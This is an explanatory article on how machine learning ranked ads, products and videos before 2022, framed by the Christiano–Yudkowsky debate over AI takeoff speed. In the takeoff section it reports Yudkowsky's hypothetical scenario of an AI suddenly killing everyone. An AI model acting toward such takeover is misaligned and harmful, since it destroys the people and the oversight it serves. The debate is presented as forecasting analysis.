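# Machine learning in advertising, search and recommendation before 2022, and what its economic size says about the path to general AI

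## What is the dispute, and why does advertising revenue matter to it?

Machine learning is software whose settings come from data instead of rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies used it on a large scale to predict what people would click on, watch or buy, and most people encountered the results daily. Google and Facebook used such predictions to choose advertisements, Amazon and Alibaba to choose products, and Netflix and ByteDance (the Chinese owner of TikTok) to choose videos. All of these firms became very large. People who forecast AI disagree about whether that growth was an early economic success for AI and, if it was, whether it is evidence about the arrival of systems with roughly human abilities.

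On 30 April 2022, Alex Altair asked on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI, why deep learning had not yet generated significant economic value, or whether it had done so with little publicity. He had been impressed by AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and by a string of systems since. He felt sure that such general abilities must be worth a great deal of money, yet he could not find the products he expected, such as playlists of machine-composed music or self-driving cars that anyone could buy. He suggested that the research might not carry over to products, that the models might cost too much to run, or that turning an invention into something popular might take years. Regulators might also stand in the way, the laboratories might be holding back, or deep learning might already be part of the economy where he could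 not see it. One reply rejected the premise, arguing that deep learning already powered the recommendations, search results and advertisements on everybody's phone.

### The terms

Altair asked only about deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous layer, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function and passes on the results. Training adjusts the weights until the final numbers are close to the right answers in the data. Plenty of machine learning uses no neural network, and a firm can move from this older kind to deep learning without any visible break in its revenue.

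Commercial machine learning usually relies on supervised learning, in which a developer collects many inputs paired with their correct outputs and software fits a function from one to the other. *Introduction to Deep Learning*, a set of course slides by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, lists applications from predicting house prices to machine translation. For advertising, the input is the ad and some facts about the user, and the output is one if the user clicked and zero if not. In his sample table, a 41-year-old clicked on ad 93242 and an 80-year-old did not click on ad 93287. With enough such rows, the function can estimate how likely a given user is to click on a given ad. In the lecture *supervised learning with neural networks*, Ng calls online advertising "possibly the single most lucrative application of deep learning" and credits supervised learning with almost all the economic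 value that neural networks had created up to then. These are informal judgments, not measurements, but Ng knew the industry well.

A click predictor is narrow AI, a system for one kind of task. General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that could do most of the intellectual work that people do. General-purpose AI falls between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as producing text, images and audio or operating a computer. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says not to confuse it with AGI, since several existing systems qualify as general-purpose. Generative AI refers to models that produce text, images or code, including those behind ChatGPT. The large ones are the best-known general-purpose systems.

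Businesses did not use most of this vocabulary. Taddy, in *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a decade in which companies relied increasingly on data to optimize their operations, under names such as "Big Data" and "Data Science". Better deep networks then made it easier to apply machine learning automatically across different kinds of data. Because much of this work went by other names, two well-informed people could disagree in 2022 about whether AI had earned much money.

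### Two views of takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for AI's shift from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, set out the gradualist view in his essay "Takeoff speeds" on 24 February 2018. He expects weaker AI to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds general AI. He made this claim testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. By the same logic, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

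An economy that grows by a share *g* each year doubles in *T* years when (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten that sums up the debate. That is growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in eight years takes about 9% a year, doubling in four takes 19%, and doubling in one takes 100%. So Christiano expects the world economy to grow for several years at roughly seven times its present rate before growth turns explosive. The four-year doubling must be complete before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise the condition would normally be met automatically, because an economy that doubles in one year has normally also doubled over the four years ending at that moment.

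People usually call this "slow takeoff", which misleads newcomers. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a transition lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's version could take less than a decade. He adds that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world, sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his main opponent, considers this wording disingenuous, because the effect comes sooner only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, which believers in a slow takeoff tend to expect later.

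Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used estimates of past world output to check whether every doubling in *n* years came after an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or fewer. He found two apparent exceptions to this four-to-one pattern. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC although it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or fewer, and it probably also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Both exceptions are uncertain because the data for those millennia are sparse. A faster takeoff, on Christiano's definition, would therefore have few precedents and none in recorded modern growth.

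Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that speeds up growth almost as much, because there is profit in doing so. If a project can raise enough money to train a system powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for somebody to raise half as much, train a system that merely transformed the world, and collect the profits in the meantime. He has some doubt about this view, and gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay.

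Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the discontinuity view, also called "fast takeoff", on which AI's effect on the economy stays modest until a sudden jump near general AI. On 14 September 2021 he went through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage and then argued with Christiano in a chat, transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky expects world output "to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". In his central scenario, growth remains at around 5% a year (his rough figure) until an AI kills everyone within seconds. If that event counts as a doubling of output, he is happy to bet that output will not double over any four-year period before it.

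Yudkowsky accepts that general AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor reached criticality, its pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical but produced next to no power. A year before Bitcoin, nobody ran a cryptocurrency with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Astral Codex Ten essay illustrates the point with a toy model in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything. The growth rate is constant, so a plot of the right quantity would show a smooth line, but people living through the change would not call it smooth.

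Yudkowsky's favorite example is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a lot of unused ability. He says AI companies constantly select for usefulness and so will leave no such ability unused. Yudkowsky answers that chimpanzees can't build reactors because they lack generality, and that the human case proves a modest addition to a brain can open many domains at once. Whether AI development will run into an addition like that is perhaps their deepest disagreement, and neither had a direct way to test it in 2021.

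Two further disagreements concern money more directly. Yudkowsky thinks the need for permission limits the modern economy more than a lack of inventions does. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes a year, and an AI good enough to drive a car may exist for years before governments allow it on the road. He concludes that weak AI cannot raise output much. He also expects AI that improves AI to behave like a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 but grows without limit at 1.001. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. He expects the mediocre AI to speed up research visibly, doubling the pace of the whole field and then doubling it again in less time.

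In a gradual takeoff, governments and companies would see the change coming and could test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones, though events would be messy and no single actor would control them. A sudden takeoff would give them no such chance to prepare, and whatever safety methods already existed would have to work on the first attempt.

### The case of advertising

Christiano and Yudkowsky argue largely by analogy. Christiano's side cites the Industrial Revolution and the steady improvement of chess programs, while Yudkowsky's cites the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares the exchange to a tennis match, since each side can always answer with another example. Advertising and recommendation provide more direct evidence because they used AI itself, and they earned money over many years in firms that publish their accounts. They were also the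 largest source of income that anyone could plausibly attribute to AI before general-purpose models existed. If weaker AI has measurable economic effects before general AI arrives, this is the obvious place to look for them.

Gradualists can take the record as support for their view, since AI became useful in one domain after another and earned more as it improved, without a sudden jump. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano forecast the "gradually escalating value of AI in lots of different industries", and he thought the effect could be huge without a great many firms taking part. In the scenario he sketched, Google and its peers come to make up 10 to 20% of the US economy. Someone who expects this could see a handful of advertising companies growing rich on machine learning as its early stages.

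Yudkowsky's view is also consistent with these facts. When Christiano asked whether ten more years of large economic effects without general AI would surprise him, he said only mildly. He could imagine people building "a bunch of neat stuff" wherever a program can learn by playing against itself or somebody can collect data on a massive scale, and clicks are easy to collect on that scale. Advertising is also an exception to his point about permission, because a slightly better prediction earns money at once and no regulator has to approve it. On this reading, weak AI is profitable only in some parts of the economy, and the ad business grew rich in one of them while world output stayed on its earlier trend. Its success is not evidence about the other parts.

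The two readings reflect a disagreement about what to count. Yudkowsky pressed Christiano on whether the technology that must first attract trillions in investment is AI in general or the kind that leads to AGI. If only the second counts, a click predictor may be irrelevant however much it earns. Christiano doubted that the line could be drawn so sharply, because he thought the helpful techniques are "all the same stuff" across the uses of machine learning. He later treated the yearly revenue of general AI systems as a way to score the two views, which excludes most of the advertising business.

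That these companies are enormous, that AI has already changed the economy, and that AI progress is gradual are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. The size of the business can be measured from company accounts, once one has settled which firms and which lines of income to include. It is harder to establish whether machine learning caused the income, because a search engine with hundreds of millions of users would sell advertisements even if it chose them by crude rules. That would require comparing a firm's actual revenue with what it would have earned without the technology, which no company reports.

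Even if the income is large and well documented, that would not settle what it shows about general AI. Christiano's formulation concerns world output, and revenue can overstate a technology's contribution to output, since an advertiser's payment to Google may be money that a newspaper would otherwise have received. Revenue can also understate what a technology is worth. Yudkowsky remarked, about income from the coding model Codex, that competing sellers may earn much less than the value they create.

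## How does machine learning decide which ad is shown and what it costs?

When someone types a query into Google, the company sells the advertising space on the results page while the page loads. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013), a paper by Google engineers, describes the process. Software first gathers the ads whose advertisers chose a keyword that matches the query. The match can be loose. In an example from *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014), an advertiser who picked "dog food" also reaches people searching for "pet food". A model then estimates the probability that the user will click on each ad if it is shown. An auction combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids to determine which ads appear, in what order, and what each advertiser will owe for a click. Google charges the advertiser only if the user clicks. Either way,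 the system logs the outcome as a training example, which it uses to update the model for later queries.

Facebook users don't type a query, so the candidates are the ads whose advertisers asked to reach people like them. In an abstract for a talk at the conference MLconf, a Facebook speaker said the company had over one million active advertisers and that its system evaluated many trillions of candidate matches every day. Facebook had about 750 million daily users at the time, so each trillion matches works out to about 1,300 per user per day.

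Sellers did not always need predictions like these. From 1994, websites mostly sold advertising by the view, according to Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*. The advertiser paid a flat fee, typically for 1,000 showings, and carried the risk that nobody would respond. In 1997 Overture, a search-advertising company that Yahoo later bought, began to charge by the click. This moved the risk to the seller, who earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks on. Charging by the click also gives the search engine a reason to show ads that users find relevant, as McMahan and colleagues point out in slides for a talk on their paper.

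### Ranking and price

The click-through rate (CTR) of an ad is the share of its views that lead to a click. To compare an ad that bids high with an ad that people like to click on, the seller converts both into expected revenue per thousand views, or eCPM (effective cost per mille, from the Latin for thousand):

eCPM = 1000 × bid per click × predicted CTR

Suppose two ads compete for one space. Ad A has a bid of $2.00 and a CTR of 1%, so a thousand views should bring 10 clicks at up to $2.00 each, an eCPM of $20. Ad B has a bid of $0.50 and a CTR of 5%, so a thousand views should bring 50 clicks. Its eCPM is $25, so it wins the space.

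Under the second-price rule, the winner, B, pays the lowest price per click at which it would still have won, not its full bid. *Online Ad Auctions* (Varian, 2009) gives this price as the next ad's bid times its predicted CTR, divided by the winner's predicted CTR. For B, this is $2.00 × 1% ÷ 5% = $0.40. At that price, B's 50 clicks per thousand views bring in $20, which equals A's eCPM.

Now suppose the model predicts a 3% CTR for B when the true rate is 5%. B's eCPM drops to $15, so A wins and pays $0.50 × 3% ÷ 1% = $1.50 a click. A's 10 clicks bring in $15, a quarter less than the seller would have earned with the correct prediction. If each bid is what a click is worth to the bidder, the space also goes to the advertiser who gets less value from it, since A's 10 clicks are worth $20 to A and B's 50 would have been worth $25 to B.

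The table shows the effects of other errors in B's predicted CTR. B's true CTR is always 5%, and the model's prediction for A is always correct.

| What the seller does | Winner | Price per click | Clicks per 1,000 views | Revenue per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts B's CTR correctly (5%) | B | $0.40 | 50 | $20.00 |
| Predicts 3% | A | $1.50 | 10 | $15.00 |
| Predicts 4.5% | B | $0.44 | 50 | $22.22 |
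| Predicts 10% | B | $0.20 | 50 | $10.00 |
| Ignores CTR and ranks by bid alone | A | $0.50 | 10 | $5.00 |

Overestimating B's CTR does more damage here than underestimating it. After an overestimate, B still wins, but the price is based on 100 clicks per thousand views and only 50 arrive. A slight underestimate raises revenue because B pays more per click. With a single ad space, revenue per thousand views equals the runner-up's predicted eCPM times the ratio of the winner's true CTR to its predicted CTR.

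The bottom row is roughly how Yahoo ran its auction in 2006. Edelman and colleagues report that it ranked advertisers purely by bid. The gap in the example is fourfold because the two ads were chosen to be very different, and real advertisers would also have adjusted their bids. Yahoo's total revenue in 2005 was $5.26 billion, and people in the industry believed that more than half of it came from these auctions. Google, which did use click-through rates, earned $6.14 billion that year, over 98% of it from its own auctions. So a search engine could earn billions from advertising without using click prediction to rank ads.

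More accurate click prediction increases efficiency but can decrease revenue, according to slides published by the American Antitrust Institute (2018). Suppose two ads each bid $1.00 per click and each have an average CTR of 2%. If a model predicts only these averages, the ads tie, so the winner pays its full $1.00 and 1,000 views bring in $20 from 20 clicks. A finer model might predict that half of the users click on the first ad 3% of the time and on the second 1% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. Each ad then wins the users who like it and pays $1.00 × 1% ÷ 3%, or about $0.33 per click. Clicks per 1,000 views rise to 30, which is good for users and advertisers, but the seller's revenue falls to $10 because neither ad has a close rival any more. More bidders reduce the problem, since a strong runner-up keeps the price up.

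Results pages usually have several ad spaces, and people click more on the ones near the top. Varian treats an ad's expected CTR as the product of one number for the ad and another for the position. If moving from fourth to third place raises clicks by 20% on average, an ad that gets 100 clicks in fourth place should get 120 in third. The ranking uses the number for the ad but not the one for the position. Google estimated the CTR each ad would have in the top position, so that ads lower down wouldn't seem less appealing because of their position. Each advertiser then pays just enough to stay ahead of the one below. If there are fewer ads than spaces, the last advertiser pays the reserve price, a minimum that the seller sets.

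By 2008 Google had replaced the plain CTR with a broader Quality Score, which Google (2008) described as a measure of the ad's relevance to the user. The score affected both the order of the ads and the price advertisers paid. Google chose what went into the score and set the reserve price, so it could raise prices without improving its predictions.

### Where the price rule came from

Overture originally charged advertisers exactly what they bid, and this made its auction unstable. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, one space gets 200 clicks an hour and another gets 100, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The second advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a space. The first then has no reason to bid more than $2.02, the second responds with $2.03, and so on. Whoever can change bids fastest wins, so advertisers spent money on bidding robots. Overture supplied one of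 its own. According to *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, this paper on bidding

 from those years, the program raised an advertiser's bid one cent at a time to reach the best position the advertiser could afford, and lowered it when there was money to save. If the top advertiser was paying $0.80 and the next one $0.60, the program would cut the top bid to $0.61.

Google designed an auction in the autumn of 2001 and launched it in February 2002 as AdWords Select. Each advertiser paid only the minimum needed to keep its position. In the example above, if everyone bids what a click is worth to them, the first advertiser pays $4 a click and the second pays $2, and neither gains by changing its bid. Economists call this the generalized second-price auction. It removed most of the reward for reacting quickly to rivals' bids, and Overture later adopted it.

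In this auction, an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Suppose the second space got 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. In the top space, the first advertiser would gain $6 on each of 200 clicks, or $1,200. If it bid below $4 and dropped one place, it would gain $8 on each of 199 clicks, or $1,592. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction removes this incentive by charging each advertiser for the value the others lose because it takes part. In the original example, without the first advertiser, the second would get 100 extra clicks worth $4 each and the third would get 100 clicks worth $2 each, so the first advertiser pays $600 an hour, compared with $800 under Google's rule.

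Google considered switching to VCG in the summer of 2002. Varian and Harris write that it shelved the idea because the existing auction was growing fast and needed the engineers' attention, and because VCG was harder to explain and required advertisers to raise their bids. Google introduced a version of VCG in late 2012 for ads on other websites, and Facebook also used VCG. When there is only one space, as in the example of ads A and B, the two rules give the same price. This design work involved no machine learning, so any revenue it added has to be counted separately from revenue due to machine learning.

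### Calibration

If an auction multiplies bids by predicted click probabilities, those probabilities must be accurate as well as correctly ordered. McMahan and colleagues call predictions calibrated on a slice of data if, on average, when the model predicts *p*, the observed click-through rate is near *p*. For example, about 2% of the views with a predicted probability of 2% should lead to a click.

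If the model doubles every ad's predicted CTR, the ranking and prices stay the same, because the factor of two cancels in the price formula. But if the seller sets the reserve price per view, it has to divide by the predicted CTR to get a price per click, so a doubled prediction halves the minimum price per click. The error also matters when an advertiser paying per click competes with one paying per view. The worst errors are those that differ between ads in the same auction, as with B above.

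A model that gives every ad the overall average CTR is perfectly calibrated on the whole data set but useless for choosing among ads, so McMahan and colleagues want good calibration across many slices of the data. After the main model, they add a correction step that fits a function mapping predicted click rates to observed ones. A simple choice is τ(*p*) = γ*p*^κ, with γ and κ fitted to the data. They got less bias at the high and low ends with a more flexible function made of straight segments, constrained only to never decrease as the prediction rises. Because the correction is a separate step, auction designers can also work without knowing much about the model.

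A calibration correction changes which ads win, and so changes the clicks that the system records and uses for the next correction. McMahan and colleagues say this feedback loop rules out theoretical guarantees about the effect of calibration without strong additional assumptions.

### Rare clicks and rare features

Sellers often have to price an ad before the ad has had enough views for them to estimate its CTR by counting clicks, because new ads appear constantly and many queries are unusual. An ad with a true CTR of 1% gets about 100 clicks in 10,000 views, with random variation of about 10 either way, so the estimate is typically off by around 10%. After only 100 views, there is a 37% chance that nobody has clicked.

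A model gets around this by learning from features that the ad shares with other ads, such as words in its text, words in the query or the user's country. These features are extremely sparse, and each example in the Google system had only hundreds of nonzero features out of possible billions. In some of the models, half of the unique features occurred only once in a training set of billions of examples. A feature that appears once is almost useless for predicting clicks, but nobody knows in advance which features those will be. Google therefore added a feature to the model only after it had appeared a certain number of times. One version of this method reduced the memory used in training by 66% with almost no loss of accuracy.

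Clicks are rare, so most of the data records people ignoring ads. McMahan and colleagues kept every query that led to at least one ad click, and only a fraction *r* of the rest. This alone would make clicks look far too common, so they multiplied the weight of each retained query without clicks by 1/*r*. If they kept one in ten, each counted ten times. Even aggressive sampling barely affected accuracy.

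There is also no record of what would have happened to an ad that lost the auction. If the model wrongly predicts a low CTR for a new ad, the ad never appears, and the system gets no data to correct the mistake. The system must therefore sometimes show ads it has little data on, giving up some immediate revenue. McMahan and colleagues developed a way to estimate the model's uncertainty with little computation, partly to help manage this trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

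### From counting clicks to deep learning

Google (2002) announced that AdWords Select ranked ads by combining the price per click with "ad performance (click-thru rate)". An engineer can compute such a rate by dividing an ad's past clicks by its past views, which is barely machine learning. Much of what the auction needed was therefore available before anyone trained a large model.

By 2013 Google was using logistic regression to predict whether a user would click an ad. The model has one adjustable weight for each feature. It adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the total *a* into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^−*a*). A total of −3.9 gives a probability of about 2%, and a total of −3.2 gives about 4%. After each view, the software changes the weights of the features present in proportion to the error. If the model predicted 2%, those weights go down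 by 0.02 times a step size when the user doesn't click and up by 0.98 times the step size when the user does. One click therefore cancels 49 views without a click, and the weights settle when one view in fifty leads to a click, as predicted.

The software learns online, using each example once, as it arrives. The step size shrinks separately for each feature as examples of it accumulate, so the weights of common features become stable while those of rare ones can still change quickly. The algorithm also leaves a weight at exactly zero until there is enough evidence to move it, which saved storage because Google copied the trained model to many data centers and did not have to store the zeros.

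Google's engineers knew about deep learning but chose a single layer because it let them handle larger data sets and models, with billions of weights. They also tried dropout, a neural-network technique that randomly hides some of the inputs during training, but it usually made predictions worse. They thought dropout helped in image recognition because images are dense with overlapping information, whereas hiding features in sparse click data lost information. So counting Google's search-advertising income before 2013 as a product of deep learning overstates deep learning's economic contribution.

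A single layer can learn that young people click more and that game ads get more clicks, but it cannot learn that young people click on game ads in particular unless an engineer adds that combination as a feature. Facebook dealt with this by putting decision trees in front of the logistic regression. A decision tree sorts views with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user is under 25 and whether the ad is for a game, until each view reaches an endpoint. Boosting builds many trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The endpoints that a view reaches become features for the logistic regression, so the trees find the useful combinations and the regression weighs them. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reported that the two methods together beat either one alone by over 3%.

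Deep learning in the strict sense arrived with models built around embedding tables. *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems* (Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's version, DLRM. An embedding is a short list of numbers that represents one category, such as a particular ad, page or user. An embedding table has one row per category, and the software looks up a category's row when it needs it. Training adjusts the numbers in the rows along with the rest of the model.

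The idea came partly from recommender systems. These can give each user and each product a list of numbers, and train the lists so that their dot product (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) approximates the rating the user gave the product. Factorization machines extend this to any pair of features. A model with a million features has about 500 billion possible pairs, and most of them never occur in the data, so most of the weights could not be learned if each pair had its own. Giving each feature a list of 64 numbers takes only 64 million numbers, and the dot product gives an estimate even for two features that have never appeared together.

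DLRM combines these parts into a click predictor. It looks up an embedding for each categorical feature, and a small neural network turns the continuous features, such as counts, into a list of numbers as long as each embedding. The model computes the dot product of every pair of these lists. It feeds the results, together with the processed continuous features, into a second neural network, which outputs the probability of a click. A public data set of ad clicks from the advertising company Criteo has 13 continuous and 26 categorical features, so each prediction uses 27 lists and 351 dot products.

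Almost all of the parameters are in the embedding tables. A table with 100 million rows of 64 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up 25.6 gigabytes, but the graphics processors that Naumov and colleagues used held only 16 gigabytes each. They therefore split the tables across several processors and kept a full copy of the much smaller neural networks on each one. Training could take several weeks. *DeepRecSys* (2020) describes a Facebook design whose final network has layers of only 256, 64 and 1 units, and reports that embedding tables often take up tens of gigabytes. *Embedding Compression in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that Baidu's advertising system reached 10 terabytes. At the time, DLRMs could have orders of magnitude more parameters than language models. However, a row for one ad doesn't help predict clicks on another, so the parameter count mostly reflects how many things the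 company has to keep track of.

Facebook did more than publish the design. *Learning to Collide* (2022) describes DLRM as representative of the recommendation systems that Facebook used in production.

### Automated bidding and lookalike audiences

Most advertisers want sales, not clicks, and they have little idea what a click is worth on any given occasion. Under automated bidding, the advertiser states a goal, such as a maximum of $40 per sale, and the platform computes a bid for each auction. If its model predicts that 5% of the people who click will buy, the bid is $40 × 5% = $2.00, the amount that ad A bid above. For a different user with a predicted purchase rate of 1%, the same advertiser would bid $0.40. The ranking rule then contains two predictions:

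eCPM = 1000 × value of a sale × predicted CTR × predicted purchase rate

Purchases are much rarer than clicks. With a CTR of 1% and a purchase rate of 5% per click, only one view in 2,000 ends in a sale, and an error in predicting either rate directly causes an error in the bid. Bidding is easier to automate under VCG rules, where the best bid is the value of the click. Varian and Harris report that bid optimization became much simpler once their VCG system was running. Automated bidding requires advertisers to trust the platform more, because one company now predicts the sale, sets the bid and runs the auction.

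Lookalike audiences use machine learning earlier, when the platform gathers candidates. The advertiser uploads a list of existing customers, and the platform looks for other users who resemble them. The platform can train a model to distinguish the listed customers from randomly chosen users, then score everyone else and keep the highest scorers. A shop that knows its 5,000 best customers but not what they have in common can advertise to a million similar people without describing them.

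## How does machine learning choose posts, videos, products and search results?

People visit YouTube for the videos and Google for the unpaid results. The software that orders these items predicts how the user will respond, much as it does for ads. But nobody bids for a place among them, so no bid sets a price on a response. The company has to choose what it wants more of, such as clicks, hours of viewing, purchases or something harder to measure.

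### Products that sell together

A recommender system picks items for a user from a large collection by predicting the user's response. Some systems use descriptions of the items. At the internet radio service Pandora, a trained analyst scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, and the software used these scores to match songs to listeners. Collaborative filtering uses only users' past behavior. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, consider it generally more accurate than using descriptions, but it cannot recommend a new product until somebody has bought or rated it, which is called the cold start problem.

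One form of collaborative filtering finds the customers whose purchases most resemble a shopper's and recommends what they bought. By 2003 Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products, so its software would have had to search millions of purchase histories while the shopper waited, often with no more than half a second to respond. Researchers had tested such methods on data sets about a thousand times smaller. *Amazon.com Recommendations*, by Linden, Smith and York, describes Amazon's solution, which was to compare products instead of customers. The software went through the catalog offline, recorded which products the same customers had bought, and stored the closest matches for each product in a table. When a shopper opened the site, the software only had to look up the matches for products the shopper had bought or rated and combine them.

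Ranking products by raw counts of joint purchases would fill every list with best-sellers, so recommendation software has to use a measure that discounts popularity. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between two products' purchase records. If each record holds a one for every customer who bought the product and a zero for everyone else, the cosine is the number of people who bought both, divided by the square root of one product's number of buyers times the other's. If 1,000 customers bought a tent, 4,000 bought a sleeping bag, and 600 bought both, the similarity is 600 ÷ √(1,000 × 4,000) = 0.3. A novel with a million buyers might share 800 of them with the tent, more than the sleeping bag does, but its similarity is only 800 ÷ √(1,000 × 1,000,000), or about 0.025.

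Linden and colleagues report good recommendations from as few as two or three purchases. They also say people clicked on the recommendations and bought far more often than they did in response to banner ads or best-seller lists. They helped build the system and gave no figures. Also, someone already filling a shopping cart is more likely to buy than someone glancing at a banner.

Amazon's table is a borderline case of machine learning. No programmer wrote a rule linking tents to sleeping bags, but the software only counts and divides. The cosine is also limited because it is the same in both directions, whereas a person who buys a phone may want a case but a person who buys a case rarely wants another phone. According to *How Today’s Recommender Systems Use Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM, Amazon has since turned to graph neural networks, which learn from the links between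 products, to handle these one-way relationships.

### Matrix factorization and the Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released more than 100 million ratings, on a scale of one to five stars, from about 500,000 customers of more than 17,000 films. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have about 8.5 billion cells, and almost 99% would be empty. The teams had to predict about 3 million ratings that Netflix had kept back.

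The most successful method was matrix factorization, which represents each user and product as a list of numbers, an approach that partly inspired Facebook's embeddings. Koren and colleagues, whose team led the contest for long periods, start with simple averages. Suppose the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than the average film, and Joe, a critical user, tends to give 0.3 less than the average user. The first estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is then 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

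This estimate makes no use of Joe's particular tastes, which enter through the dot product of his list and the film's:

predicted rating = overall average + film's deviation + user's deviation + (user's list · film's list)

The example continues with invented lists of two numbers each, one for romance and one for spectacle. *Titanic* has (0.8, 0.5), and Joe, who dislikes romance and mildly enjoys spectacle, has (−1.0, 0.4). The dot product is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the prediction falls to 3.3 stars. Joe then gives the film 3 stars, an error of −0.3. The software adjusts each list by adding the other list multiplied by the error and a small step size, here 0.1. *Titanic* moves to (0.83, 0.488) and Joe to (−1.024, 0.385), and the prediction becomes 3.24, slightly closer to Joe's rating.

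The software repeats this many times over all the ratings. It also pulls every number a little toward zero, so it doesn't infer an extreme taste from two or three ratings. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries in advance. In the Netflix data, the most important one separated lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads. Real systems used 20 to 100 entries or more.

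Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, an average error that counts large mistakes more heavily. Its own software scored 0.9514 stars, and the prize required 0.8563. In 2007, Koren and colleagues had an error 8.43% lower than Netflix's. By 2008, they had joined with another team, and their error was 9.46% lower than Netflix's, using a blend of more than 100 sets of predictions. A larger combined team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, won the prize in 2009, after thousands of people had worked for nearly three years to reduce the error by about a tenth of a star. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes part of the winning solution.

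According to Koren and colleagues, much of the variation in the ratings was captured by the averages for films and users, which reflect only how popular each film was and how harshly each user rated. The winning methods added smaller gains, for example by accounting for changes in a film's popularity and a user's tastes over time.

Koren and colleagues also adapted the method to data without ratings. The adapted method treats a purchase or a viewing as a probable sign of liking, and gives it more weight if the person bought the item often or watched the program for a long time. Most commercial systems have to work this way because few people rate what they watch.

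### Two stages at YouTube

YouTube has too many videos to run an elaborate model on each one whenever somebody opens the page. A model that took 50 microseconds per video would need more than eight minutes to score ten million videos, but only 25 milliseconds to score 500. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system with two neural networks. The first, the candidate generator, narrows millions of videos to a few hundred. The second, the ranking model, scores these using much more information, and the user sees the few dozen with the highest scores.

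The engineers trained the candidate generator to predict which of about a million videos a user would watch next. It gives each video an embedding, as Facebook's click predictor does for each ad. It averages the embeddings of the videos that the user watched recently, does the same for recent searches, adds facts such as location, and passes everything through several layers to produce a list of numbers for the user. The best candidates are the videos whose lists have the largest dot product with the user's. This resembles matrix factorization, but the network recomputes the user's list from recent behavior, so one new viewing can change it. The software can find the best matches quickly because it indexes the videos' lists in advance.

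This network learns from several weeks of viewing, so without a correction it would favor whatever was popular on average over that time and underrate new videos. The engineers therefore gave it the age of each training example as an extra input. When the system makes live recommendations, it sets this age to zero so that the network predicts what people watch now.

The ranking model can use more detailed features, such as how many videos the user has watched from the same channel, or whether YouTube has already shown the user this video without getting a click. It predicts watch time instead of clicks because ranking by clicks promotes videos with misleading titles and thumbnails. Suppose YouTube shows two videos to 1,000 people each. The first has a sensational thumbnail, and 100 people click on it but watch for only 30 seconds on average. Only 40 people click on the second, but they watch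 for five minutes. A model that ranks by clicks ranks the first video higher, although people watch the second for a total of 12,000 seconds and the first for only 3,000.

YouTube's engineers predicted watch time by making a small change to the logistic regression that Google used for ads. During training, a showing without a click counts once, and a showing with a click counts once for each second watched. The odds that the model learns are therefore the total seconds watched divided by the number of showings without a click. For the two videos, these are 3,000 ÷ 900 = 3.3 and 12,000 ÷ 960 = 12.5. They are close to the true averages of 3 and 12 seconds per showing because most showings get no click.

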